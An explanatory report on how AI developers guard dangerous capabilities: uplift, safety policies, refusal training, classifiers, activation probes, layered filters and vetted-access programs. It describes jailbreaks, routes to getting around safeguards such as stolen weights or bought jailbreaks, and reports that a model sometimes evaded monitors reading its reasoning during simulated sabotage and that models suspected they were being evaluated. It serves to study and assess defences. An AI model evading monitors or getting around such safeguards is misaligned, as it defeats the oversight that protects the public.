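# Safeguards and containment for dangerous AI capabilities: the evidence that they reduce risk

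## The capabilities, the countermeasures and the kinds of evidence

A few companies train general-purpose AI models that can write software, explain laboratory procedures and work through long tasks with little supervision. Those abilities help chemists and security engineers, and for the same reasons they could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company. The developers now acknowledge this about some of their models but release them anyway, arguing that safeguards on the model and security around it keep the risk acceptably low.

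### Hazardous capability and uplift

A *hazardous capability* is an ability of a model that could substantially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly through biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that governs the company's releases, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Everyday fraud and malware fall below that threshold, however common they are.

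A model can contain dangerous facts without being hazardous in this sense. A model that recites a textbook adds little for someone who owns the textbook. The hazard depends on *uplift*, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools that person has. Measured uplift therefore depends on the choice of baseline. OpenAI measures the help a novice gets against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI, according to the policy extracts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an independent organization that evaluates advanced models. Both baselines stay fixed while the tools people can use change. If the baseline included what a person can already get from a rival's model, the uplift of almost any new model would look smaller, though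 the total danger would be no less.

To estimate uplift, a developer needs a *threat model*, an explicit account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where the AI system would help. OpenAI's biology evaluations follow five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. The amount of help an AI system gives may vary widely between stages, and a person must complete all of them to carry out an attack.

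### Safeguards on the model, containment around it

*Deployment safeguards* stop or hinder misuse of a model that people can use. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, run *classifiers* (separate models that flag or block forbidden material) alongside it, monitor accounts, and vet users who want fewer restrictions. Anthropic combined several of these safeguards in November 2026, when it released one underlying model under two names, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, whose classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. When they block a request, one of Anthropic's older Claude models answers instead. Organizations that pass a verification program can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards in those fields.

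*Containment measures* are security measures of two kinds. The first protects the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The second keeps a running model inside its permitted environment, often a sealed-off computing space called a sandbox. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the risk-management group SaferAI, defines containment as information security against theft and against "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026), which describes the offline environments where the company trains and tests models, uses the word mainly for the second kind. Models at that stage may not yet have completed their safety training, so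 containment matters more for them than for a finished product.

The word "containment" in a company document can therefore refer to either job, and readers need to check which one the company means, because good performance at one is no evidence of good performance at the other. There are also three separate routes to harm. A customer can use prompts to get around the model's safeguards. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) can do damage that nobody asked for, with no malicious person involved. A thief can steal the weights, which makes the safeguards irrelevant, so a claim that deployment safeguards have reduced risk holds only if the weights have not been stolen.

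### If the capability, then the protection

Since 2023, developers have written these measures into public safety policies. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing such a policy, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies.

Under most of them, a company promises that if a model reaches a stated level of capability, it will have stated protections in place before going further. OpenAI's 2025 version has two levels. A model is rated "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and it must then have safeguards before release. A model is rated "Critical" if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and it must then have safeguards while it is still being developed.

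Stelling and colleagues describe the promise in full. The company first states its *risk tolerance*, the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then picks one measure that tracks the danger and another that tracks the strength of the protections. When the first measure crosses its threshold, the second must meet a *control threshold*. The company has to use a risk model to explain why meeting the control threshold keeps the *residual risk*, the risk that remains with the protections in place, below the tolerance. If the company cannot meet the control threshold, it pauses. If a company names no tolerance, its choice of protections still implies one, but outsiders have no stated limit to check that choice against.

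Real policies are looser than this. All twelve that METR compared describe deployment safeguards and eleven describe security for the model weights, but only nine define capability thresholds and eight state conditions for halting development. The company itself usually decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group makes a recommendation, the leadership can reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

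A policy can also leave out the protections. OpenAI's 2025 policy sets no safeguard standard for "Critical" capabilities in biology and cyberattack. The company committed to halting further development until it had specified one, and expected to update the policy before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 a model was approaching that level and OpenAI was rewriting the policy.

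OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. The company must announce the change, the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the competitor's. The reasoning has some merit, since one company's safeguards protect less when a would-be attacker can use another company's model. But it means that OpenAI can follow its policy without the risk staying the same.

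### When safeguards began to carry the argument

In the first years of these policies, developers had little need for the protections. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its confidence had until then come from its models being too weak to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. That argument is easy to check because a capability test can support it directly, but within months it could no longer be made.

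In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer confidently rule that out. The deployment measures target extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the security measures aim to prevent sophisticated non-state attackers from obtaining the model's weights. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. Anthropic stated that the deployment measures were meant to stop only *universal* jailbreaks, which work across most questions in a domain.

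OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching "High" in biology. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as the first product it treated as "High" in that field. It first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" for an unreleased model, Astra. On September 1, it designated Astra "Critical" in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had assigned that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into a working attack on the host computer. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, and it released Astra two days later with a *Safety overview* (2026).

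Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published with the model in October, includes assessments of its weapons and cyberattack capabilities. The blogger thezvi noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google, in its summary, could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. On November 30, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next models from November to January to improve its protection of model weights and its alignment standards (its bar for whether a model behaves as intended), according to HuffPost Greece's report *Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as precautionary and did not link it to any incident. At about the same time, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed replacing each company's own commitments with a common rule that every developer must demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive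 capability threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

In several of these cases, the developer activated the protections because it could no longer show that the model was harmless, and it then based its safety argument on them. This approach is cautious, but it leaves outsiders unsure how much risk the protections reduce, since safeguards on a harmless model reduce none.

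### How much lower, and how do we know?

Anyone judging a developer's claim mainly needs to know how much the measures reduce the risk and what evidence supports that estimate.

Estimating how much safeguards reduce risk requires comparing the risk without the model, with an unguarded model and with a safeguarded one. As an invented example, suppose a thousand people a year try to build a weapon, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding with ordinary tools. On average, one succeeds every century. If an unguarded model raises each person's chance to one in 10,000, one succeeds every decade. Now suppose safeguards prevent nine in ten of these people from getting the model's help, so they fall back on ordinary tools. One person then succeeds about every 53 years. The safeguards have removed nine-tenths of the risk that the model added, but successes are still almost twice as frequent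 as they were before the model existed.

A developer who reports blocking 90% of harmful requests has supplied at most one of the numbers in that calculation. The number of people trying and the uplift are still missing. Blocking 90% of requests is also not the same as stopping 90% of people, since a person can ask again. If the 10% of people who get through are also the most able to carry out their plans, the safeguards have removed much less than 90% of the added risk.

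Four kinds of evidence bear on the question.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own report | Which measures exist, how the developer tested them, and which failures it found | Whether the tests were hard enough, or what the developer missed or left out |
| Analogy with another industry | Which methods have controlled other dangers, and what a good argument for safety contains | That the same methods work on AI models, or by how much |
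| Adversarial tests, by insiders or outsiders | That a particular attack works, or how much effort failed to find one | That no attack exists, or how many people will try |
| Outcomes in the world | That misuse happened, and that the measures caught or missed particular cases | How much misuse went unseen, or what would have happened without the measures |

Developers' reports supply most of the numbers. OpenAI, for example, gives a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra on its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are useful for comparing the two models, but how well they measure protection depends on how good the jailbreaks were, and OpenAI chose them. Such reports can also be wrong for a long time without anyone outside knowing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with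 contractors over eleven months, and it lowered a verdict it had published in February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic was candid in disclosing this, but a careful reader of the February report would have been too confident for half a year.

Analogies with other industries are most useful as a source of standards. The *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI adopts the safety case as a goal in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, but concedes that matching the rigor of those industries will be hard because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability. Stelling and colleagues point to a more fundamental difference, which is that the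 older industries learned gradually from accidents, while an AI-enabled catastrophe might be too large or too permanent to learn from in that way.

A successful attack in an adversarial test shows that a safeguard has a weakness, but a failed attack establishes less, even when outsiders mount it, and models may behave differently under test. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, and that it sometimes did so while carrying out simulated sabotage. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. Help Net Security also reports that both versions voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behavior in real use harder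 to predict.

Outcomes might settle whether safeguards reduce common harms, but for rare catastrophes the evidence is mostly single cases. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). We can't tell from this case how many others the monitoring missed, or how far these scientists would have got. Similar uncertainty remains when an attack succeeds. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Outsiders can confirm the break-in, but the claim about what the safeguards would have done is the developer's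 own report.

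## How safeguards on a deployed model work

A public model has several separate safeguards that act at different times. Suppose a person with no laboratory training asks a commercial model how to purify a restricted chemical, and keeps asking questions for weeks. The developer can stop this person before the model starts to answer, while it is answering, or afterwards, when slower programs and staff review the records.

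### Refusals trained into the model

The first safeguard is training the model itself to decline certain requests, which the developer does after the model has learned to write and reason. The model reads the whole conversation, as it does for any request, and then answers, answers in part or refuses. This safeguard adds almost no computation to an answer because no second program has to run.

Trained refusals can be very effective against people who ask openly. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on requests for advanced attack work, such as linking several software flaws into one exploit. The model completed 1.5% of the requests with every safeguard on, and 2.0% with the surrounding filters removed for vetted users. The model's own refusals were enough to stop almost all of these requests, though the sample request that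 OpenAI published was not disguised.

Disguised requests are much harder to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86% of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks worked on an Anthropic model that had only its trained refusals. Removing the dangerous knowledge from the model would be more thorough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, calls this ideal but technically elusive so far, and warns that it might damage too many legitimate uses.

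### Filters on both sides of the model

Classifiers around the model make decisions independently of the model. Anthropic has published an unusually full account of how it builds them. In it, Sharma and colleagues start from a *constitution*, a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. It restricts help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, or with scaling up their production.

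The researchers then use a model without refusal training to write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translate and reword these examples and apply known jailbreak techniques to them, so that the classifiers learn to recognize the content in many forms. They add more harmless material and train two language models as classifiers on the result, one for the guarded model's inputs and one for its outputs. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

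The input classifier reads the entire prompt and decides whether the model may answer it. After each *token* (a word or part of a word) the model produces, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the text so far. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. This lets users read the answer as the model produces it, but the system can't take back what they have already seen. The safeguard can also fail when the classifier works. During testing, a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

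The prototype tested by human red teamers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation, with a longer list of permitted content, new thresholds and smaller classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. But this version faced only automated tests, so the study does not show that one system can resist skilled attackers while keeping added refusals and computation low.

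### Reading the model's internal activity

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a successor design that tackled both problems. The first pair of classifiers read questions and answers separately, so the one reading answers could miss a harmful answer that looked innocent without the question. The new design replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing power than the pair.

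To reduce the computation needed, the researchers arranged the classifiers in a *cascade*. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal. In the first cascade, about 10% of traffic reached the larger classifier. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut computation to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier needed.

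The final design uses a *linear probe* for the first stage. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The system averages the score over neighboring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about eight billion.

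In the finished system, the probe scores all exchanges and sends about 5.5% of them to an exchange classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds roughly 1% to the computation for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, one of the company's larger models. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

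Anthropic describes that as an 87% drop in refusals from the original system's 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues report a smaller drop, about a third, because they compare it with the previous generation of classifiers, which had a rate of 0.073%. Their two intermediate designs refused slightly less often than the final one, but the final one costs less and resists attacks better. The probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

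OpenAI uses similar layers. It added classifiers on activations with GPT-5.6, and for Astra it also runs classifiers that read the model's written reasoning and its actions. These are meant to catch an agent doing something its user never authorized, and they can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface ends. This monitoring covers all of Astra's use of software tools outside the company. OpenAI says it takes significant computing power but gives no figure.

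Anthropic says the checks on its Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. When a request is blocked, an older model takes over.

### After the answer

If a model answers someone's question about a restricted chemical, the developer may still find out. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the protections introduced with Claude Opus 4, including *offline monitoring*, in which classifiers read stored conversations later. Nobody is waiting for a reply, so these classifiers can be larger and slower than those running live. They can identify jailbreaks already in use, but they can't undo the help a person has received, and they work only if the company keeps records.

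A single flag is weak evidence that a user intends harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a million is a serious attempt at misuse, and a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. The filter would then flag about 500 harmless requests for every serious attempt. A pattern across many requests is better evidence, so developers also act on whole accounts. OpenAI has extended its monitoring across conversations for high-risk users, and Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk. To act on accounts, developers need to link requests to one person, which is harder if that person uses several accounts or someone else's access key. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys and for jailbreaks being sold.

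The last layer is *rapid response*, which repairs the other safeguards after someone finds a jailbreak. Anthropic offers between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. When it receives one, it can have a language model write many variations on the attack and add them to the classifier's training data. Training the new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, although deploying it can take days. Anthropic expects to make many repairs within one to ten days, but if an attack exposes a basic weakness in the design, the repair could take weeks or months.

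The value of a quick repair depends on the threat model. Anthropic assumes that a novice building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for a few days would provide only part of that help. In 2025 it expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. But it acknowledged that someone might obtain a complete plan in a short session and carry it out without further help, and its protection is weaker against threats of that kind.

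### Why layers do not simply multiply

Multiplying the failure rates of safeguard layers gives their combined failure rate only if each layer works as well on the requests that got past earlier layers as it does on harmful requests in general. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. Out of 1,000 such requests, the first layer lets 100 through. If the second catches 90 of those, 10 remain, or 1% of the total.

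That result requires the failures to be independent, meaning that a request that gets past the first layer is no more likely than any other to get past the second. Now suppose half the failures are shared. Each layer still misses 100 requests, but 50 of them are the same requests. Those 50 get past both layers, so the combined miss rate is 5%, five times what multiplication suggested. The gap widens with more layers. A third layer that also missed 10% would leave one request in 1,000 if all failures were independent, but 25 if it missed half of what had got past the other two. The correct formula for two layers is:

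P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

To use the formula, a developer has to test each layer on the attacks that beat the previous ones. Sharma and colleagues did something close to this with a sample of prompts from their red teaming. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safeguards and about 14% against one with trained refusals. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that had beaten the other layers. If it had been tested alone on ordinary harmful requests, its miss rate could easily have been much lower.

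There are good reasons to expect shared failures. Classifiers trained from the same list and the same synthetic examples may have the same gaps. Attackers also adapt, keeping the attacks that beat the whole system. And a single configuration mistake can disable several layers at once, which is one lesson from the eleven months when Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for its contractors.

Developers can reduce the overlap by choosing layers that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, even though all of them were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

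In a cascade, the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage independently misses 10%, the cascade misses 19%, which is worse than either stage alone. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of their cascade to flag the vast majority of their known attacks, even though this caused more false alarms. Readers can therefore infer little about a system's strength from its number of classifiers unless they also know whether each one can block a request on its own.

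### Missed misuse and blocked research

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the score leads to a block. For any given classifier, a lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on how many harmless requests their system could refuse, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. A better classifier can catch more misuse while blocking less legitimate work.

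The trade-off is especially difficult in biology, where dangerous and beneficial work can look the same. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because it judged that misuse could cause catastrophic harm, and because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

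In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The change mostly helped with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so by Anthropic's account the model was still not usable for professional biology research. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for misuse and wrote only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, so outsiders can't check whether protection declined.

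Average refusal rates can hide most of the harm to legitimate users. Because most users never ask about viruses, a virologist could be blocked several times a day even if the rate across all traffic is 0.05%. In a rapid-response experiment by Anthropic, the classifier wrongly blocked 17.9% of a set of advanced biology questions, and retraining it against new jailbreaks raised that to 21.5%. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cybersecurity defenders were also meeting high refusal rates across the leading models in August. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that its safeguards deliberately block some security tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous.

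### Trusted access

Developers try to ease the trade-off by giving vetted users fewer restrictions than the public, an approach called *trusted access*. Anthropic does this with Mythos and Fable. Anthropic already made such exemptions in 2025, after manually checking that an organization was legitimate, complied with its policies and kept its own systems secure.

The programs have grown quickly. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that about 200 organizations had access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos models in June 2026. They got it through Project Glasswing, an initiative for cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The early December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three levels of access, the lowest of which is open to individuals. OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak, has two levels. The table gives the main terms of both programs, with Daybreak's as of late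 November.

| Level | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on several models, but not on Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to specialized cyber models, with separate approval for the newest | Stronger verification and access controls |
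| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response and checking of software flaws | An identity or business check, multi-factor login and frequent replacement of access keys |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests and development of attack tools | Evidence of professional testing work, background checks and controlled devices and networks |
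| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Stricter device controls and an in-depth review in collaboration with the US government |

The levels can change different layers of the system. In August, Daybreak Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's trained refusals in place, so the model completed only 2.0% of the advanced requests described earlier. Daybreak Red offered a separately trained model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, that completed 95.0% of them, according to OpenAI. For users of that model, most of the trained refusals are gone too, and protection depends on vetting, monitoring and account security.

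Anthropic still forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference at every level. It also keeps records of members' use to look for misuse. But organizations that are already exempt from record-keeping for its Fable or Mythos models can use the program internally without any data retention, which removes much of the material that offline monitoring needs. Applicants attest to many of the required security controls themselves, so part of the protection depends on self-reporting.

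A company can also give customers the benefit of a powerful model without letting them direct it. Anthropic lets approved security firms use its models for clients, provided the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed. It accepts applications for defensive products on similar terms, but not yet for products in which customers can write their own prompts.

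Vetting establishes who is asking, but it can't ensure that they will use the model as promised. An approved employee may misuse it, or an outsider may steal an approved account, so short-lived access keys and limits on the number of users matter as much as the initial check. Selective access also gives developers new power, because they now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out. A legitimate researcher whose application fails has to work with the restricted model.

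## What developers claim and what they publish

Almost everything outsiders know about these safeguards comes from the companies that run them. Besides its safety policy, a company may publish a *system card* for a model, with the results of tests on it. Some companies also publish longer reports in which they argue that their protections are strong enough. These documents mostly describe measures and tests, and the claim about risk may be a single sentence.

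### What makes a claim testable

The claim usually depends on a word such as "sufficient", "robust" or "acceptable". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the policy described earlier, requires a model with "High" capability to have, before release, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Two people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether OpenAI had met that requirement.

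To test a claim like this, an outsider needs to know which attacker the safeguards should stop, what harm they should prevent, how strong the protection has to be, and how much remaining risk the company will accept. A company that hasn't specified the attacker can dismiss any successful attack as the work of someone more skilled than the safeguards were meant to stop. If it hasn't said how strong the protection has to be, it can call the safeguards a success whether a new jailbreak appears once a month or once a day.

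Suppose a company wrote that a team of five biology graduates would have less than a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in three months. It also wrote that it would accept at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year of its model contributing to an attack that killed a thousand people. Outsiders could test the first claim by hiring such teams and counting how many succeeded. They couldn't observe the one-in-10,000 chance directly, but they could ask for the calculation behind the company's risk estimate and dispute its inputs.

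### How Anthropic reads its own standard

In its ASL-3 report from May 2025, Anthropic explains how it interpreted its own promise. The company's policy at the time required safeguards that made it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's abilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is fairly clear who the attackers are and what counts as harm. The attackers are individuals or groups with a basic scientific or technical background, and the harm is whatever AI adds to what they could have done with the tools of 2023. The meaning of "robust" is less clear.

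Anthropic decided that it couldn't define that word numerically. It argued that nobody had yet established that AI helps people build and use such weapons, so there were no solid statistics for calculating the chance of a catastrophe or the expected damage. It settled on a mostly qualitative reading, under which it would identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone obtain and use one of these weapons, and put "significant obstacles" in those paths.

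Anthropic also considered stricter readings of the policy, under which it would have to guard against every path, however unlikely, or make its safeguards 100% effective against the paths it had identified. It rejected these readings because the policy already called for rapid repairs and monitoring, which make sense only if safeguards sometimes fail. The policy also called for "proportional" measures, and Anthropic thought extreme restrictions would have drawbacks that outweighed their benefits and could take effort away from its other work on reducing risk.

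These are good arguments against demanding perfection, but many standards lie between perfection and "significant obstacles". Without data on attacks, a company can't calculate the chance of a catastrophe with any confidence, but it can still set a target for the protection itself, such as the number of hours a skilled attacker should need or the share of days on which a working jailbreak is public. Anthropic did forecast that share, but it made no commitment to stay within the forecast.

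The phrase does rule out the situation that existed when Anthropic wrote the standard, in which almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said its aim was to end that situation, and an outsider could check roughly whether it had succeeded by searching for jailbreaks that still work. But the policy also required red teaming to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help, which is harder to establish. Part of Anthropic's evidence came from tests of earlier classifiers, and it acknowledged that the ones it deployed were smaller and might be less robust.

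Anthropic then considers seven ways an attacker might get prolonged help, and judges a publicly known jailbreak the most likely. The attacker could also find a private jailbreak, buy one, abuse a trusted customer's exemption, steal the weights, use a copy that someone else stole, or piece together answers to innocent-looking questions. Anthropic considers each of these six routes unlikely but does not say how unlikely. If each independently had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 26%.

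Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. The public version omits company secrets, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses. Anthropic refers to internal documents for two of the policy's seven criteria, which cover its detailed threat models and the protection of models that run on other companies' systems. Publishing a detailed list of routes to a biological weapon would be reckless, but without one, outsiders can't examine the judgment that a novice would need weeks or months of help. Much of the argument depends on that judgment. Anthropic consulted Deloitte and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, among others, about its threat models, but its decision to exclude threats that need only a short exchange from its main analysis was provisional.

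In a footnote to the report, Anthropic wrote that if its output classifiers failed and the model answered harmful questions, it would consider this somewhat worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such failures to be rare. The bioweapon classifiers were later off for contractors for eleven months. That may count as one failure, and it affected contractors rather than the general public, but a forecast that failures will be rare doesn't limit how long each one lasts. A limit on total hours without protection would have been a better standard.

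### How twelve policies compare

Anthropic's report is more explicit than the policies most companies publish. In the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues assessed the policies of all twelve companies that had published one under the Seoul commitments. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and weighted them by importance. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned in its policy) to 100% (exemplary), with 25% meaning partial coverage with few details.

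Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

Many of the lowest scores were for the details that make a claim testable. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and none expressed that tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. None gave a measurable threshold for its deployment safeguards, such as requiring that jailbreaks succeed less than 1% of the time. Companies also scored low on proof and outside checks.

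| What the policy should contain | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that containment measures meet their threshold | Amazon, 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 25%; the other eight 10% or less |
| Proof that deployment measures meet their threshold | 25%, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon | The other six lower |
| Outside verification of containment measures | Anthropic and OpenAI, 25% | No other company described a substantive process |
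| Outside verification of deployment measures | OpenAI and G42, 25%, both at the company's discretion | Anthropic 10% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | All twelve scored zero |

"Proof" here means showing in advance that the measures are strong enough to meet the company's own threshold. Amazon scored 50% for using formal methods, mathematical techniques for checking that a system behaves as specified, on some of its security measures. Several companies that scored 25% had committed to testing their measures. Such tests can expose weaknesses, but proof also requires a company to say beforehand what result would be good enough.

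Companies described containment in more detail than deployment safeguards. Amazon had the highest score for containment measures, 74%, for nearly three pages on its security, including named encryption standards. The highest score for deployment measures was 40%, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because security teams can borrow established methods from cybersecurity, while companies trying to prevent misuse of AI have no comparable precedent. An auditor can check whether a company uses a particular encryption standard, but there is no accepted standard for how well a classifier should resist jailbreaks.

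A developer can describe its containment measures in detail without saying how secure they need to be. OpenAI scored 40% for describing its measures and only 10% for stating the level of security they had to reach.

The scores measure what companies promised in writing, not how safe their models are. A company would score well if it published a detailed policy and ignored it, but badly if it had strong private practices and a short policy. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card although its policy promised to share evaluation results. Their method also gives credit for any threshold, even one that is far too high. The scores also involve judgment, and SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

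The study is most useful for showing what companies could already promise. A company that matched the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting tolerances and thresholds, it would score only 39%. Some gaps therefore exist because companies have not adopted methods their peers already use, but others may exist because nobody has worked out a good method yet.

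### Tests with the safeguards off and on

Companies could supply part of the missing evidence by testing each model twice, without safeguards and with them, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) recommend in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. The model without safeguards should answer every request it can, so that its results approximate what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards or stealing the weights. The test with safeguards estimates how much of that help an ordinary user can still get, although the true amount may be higher because testers can't try every jailbreak.

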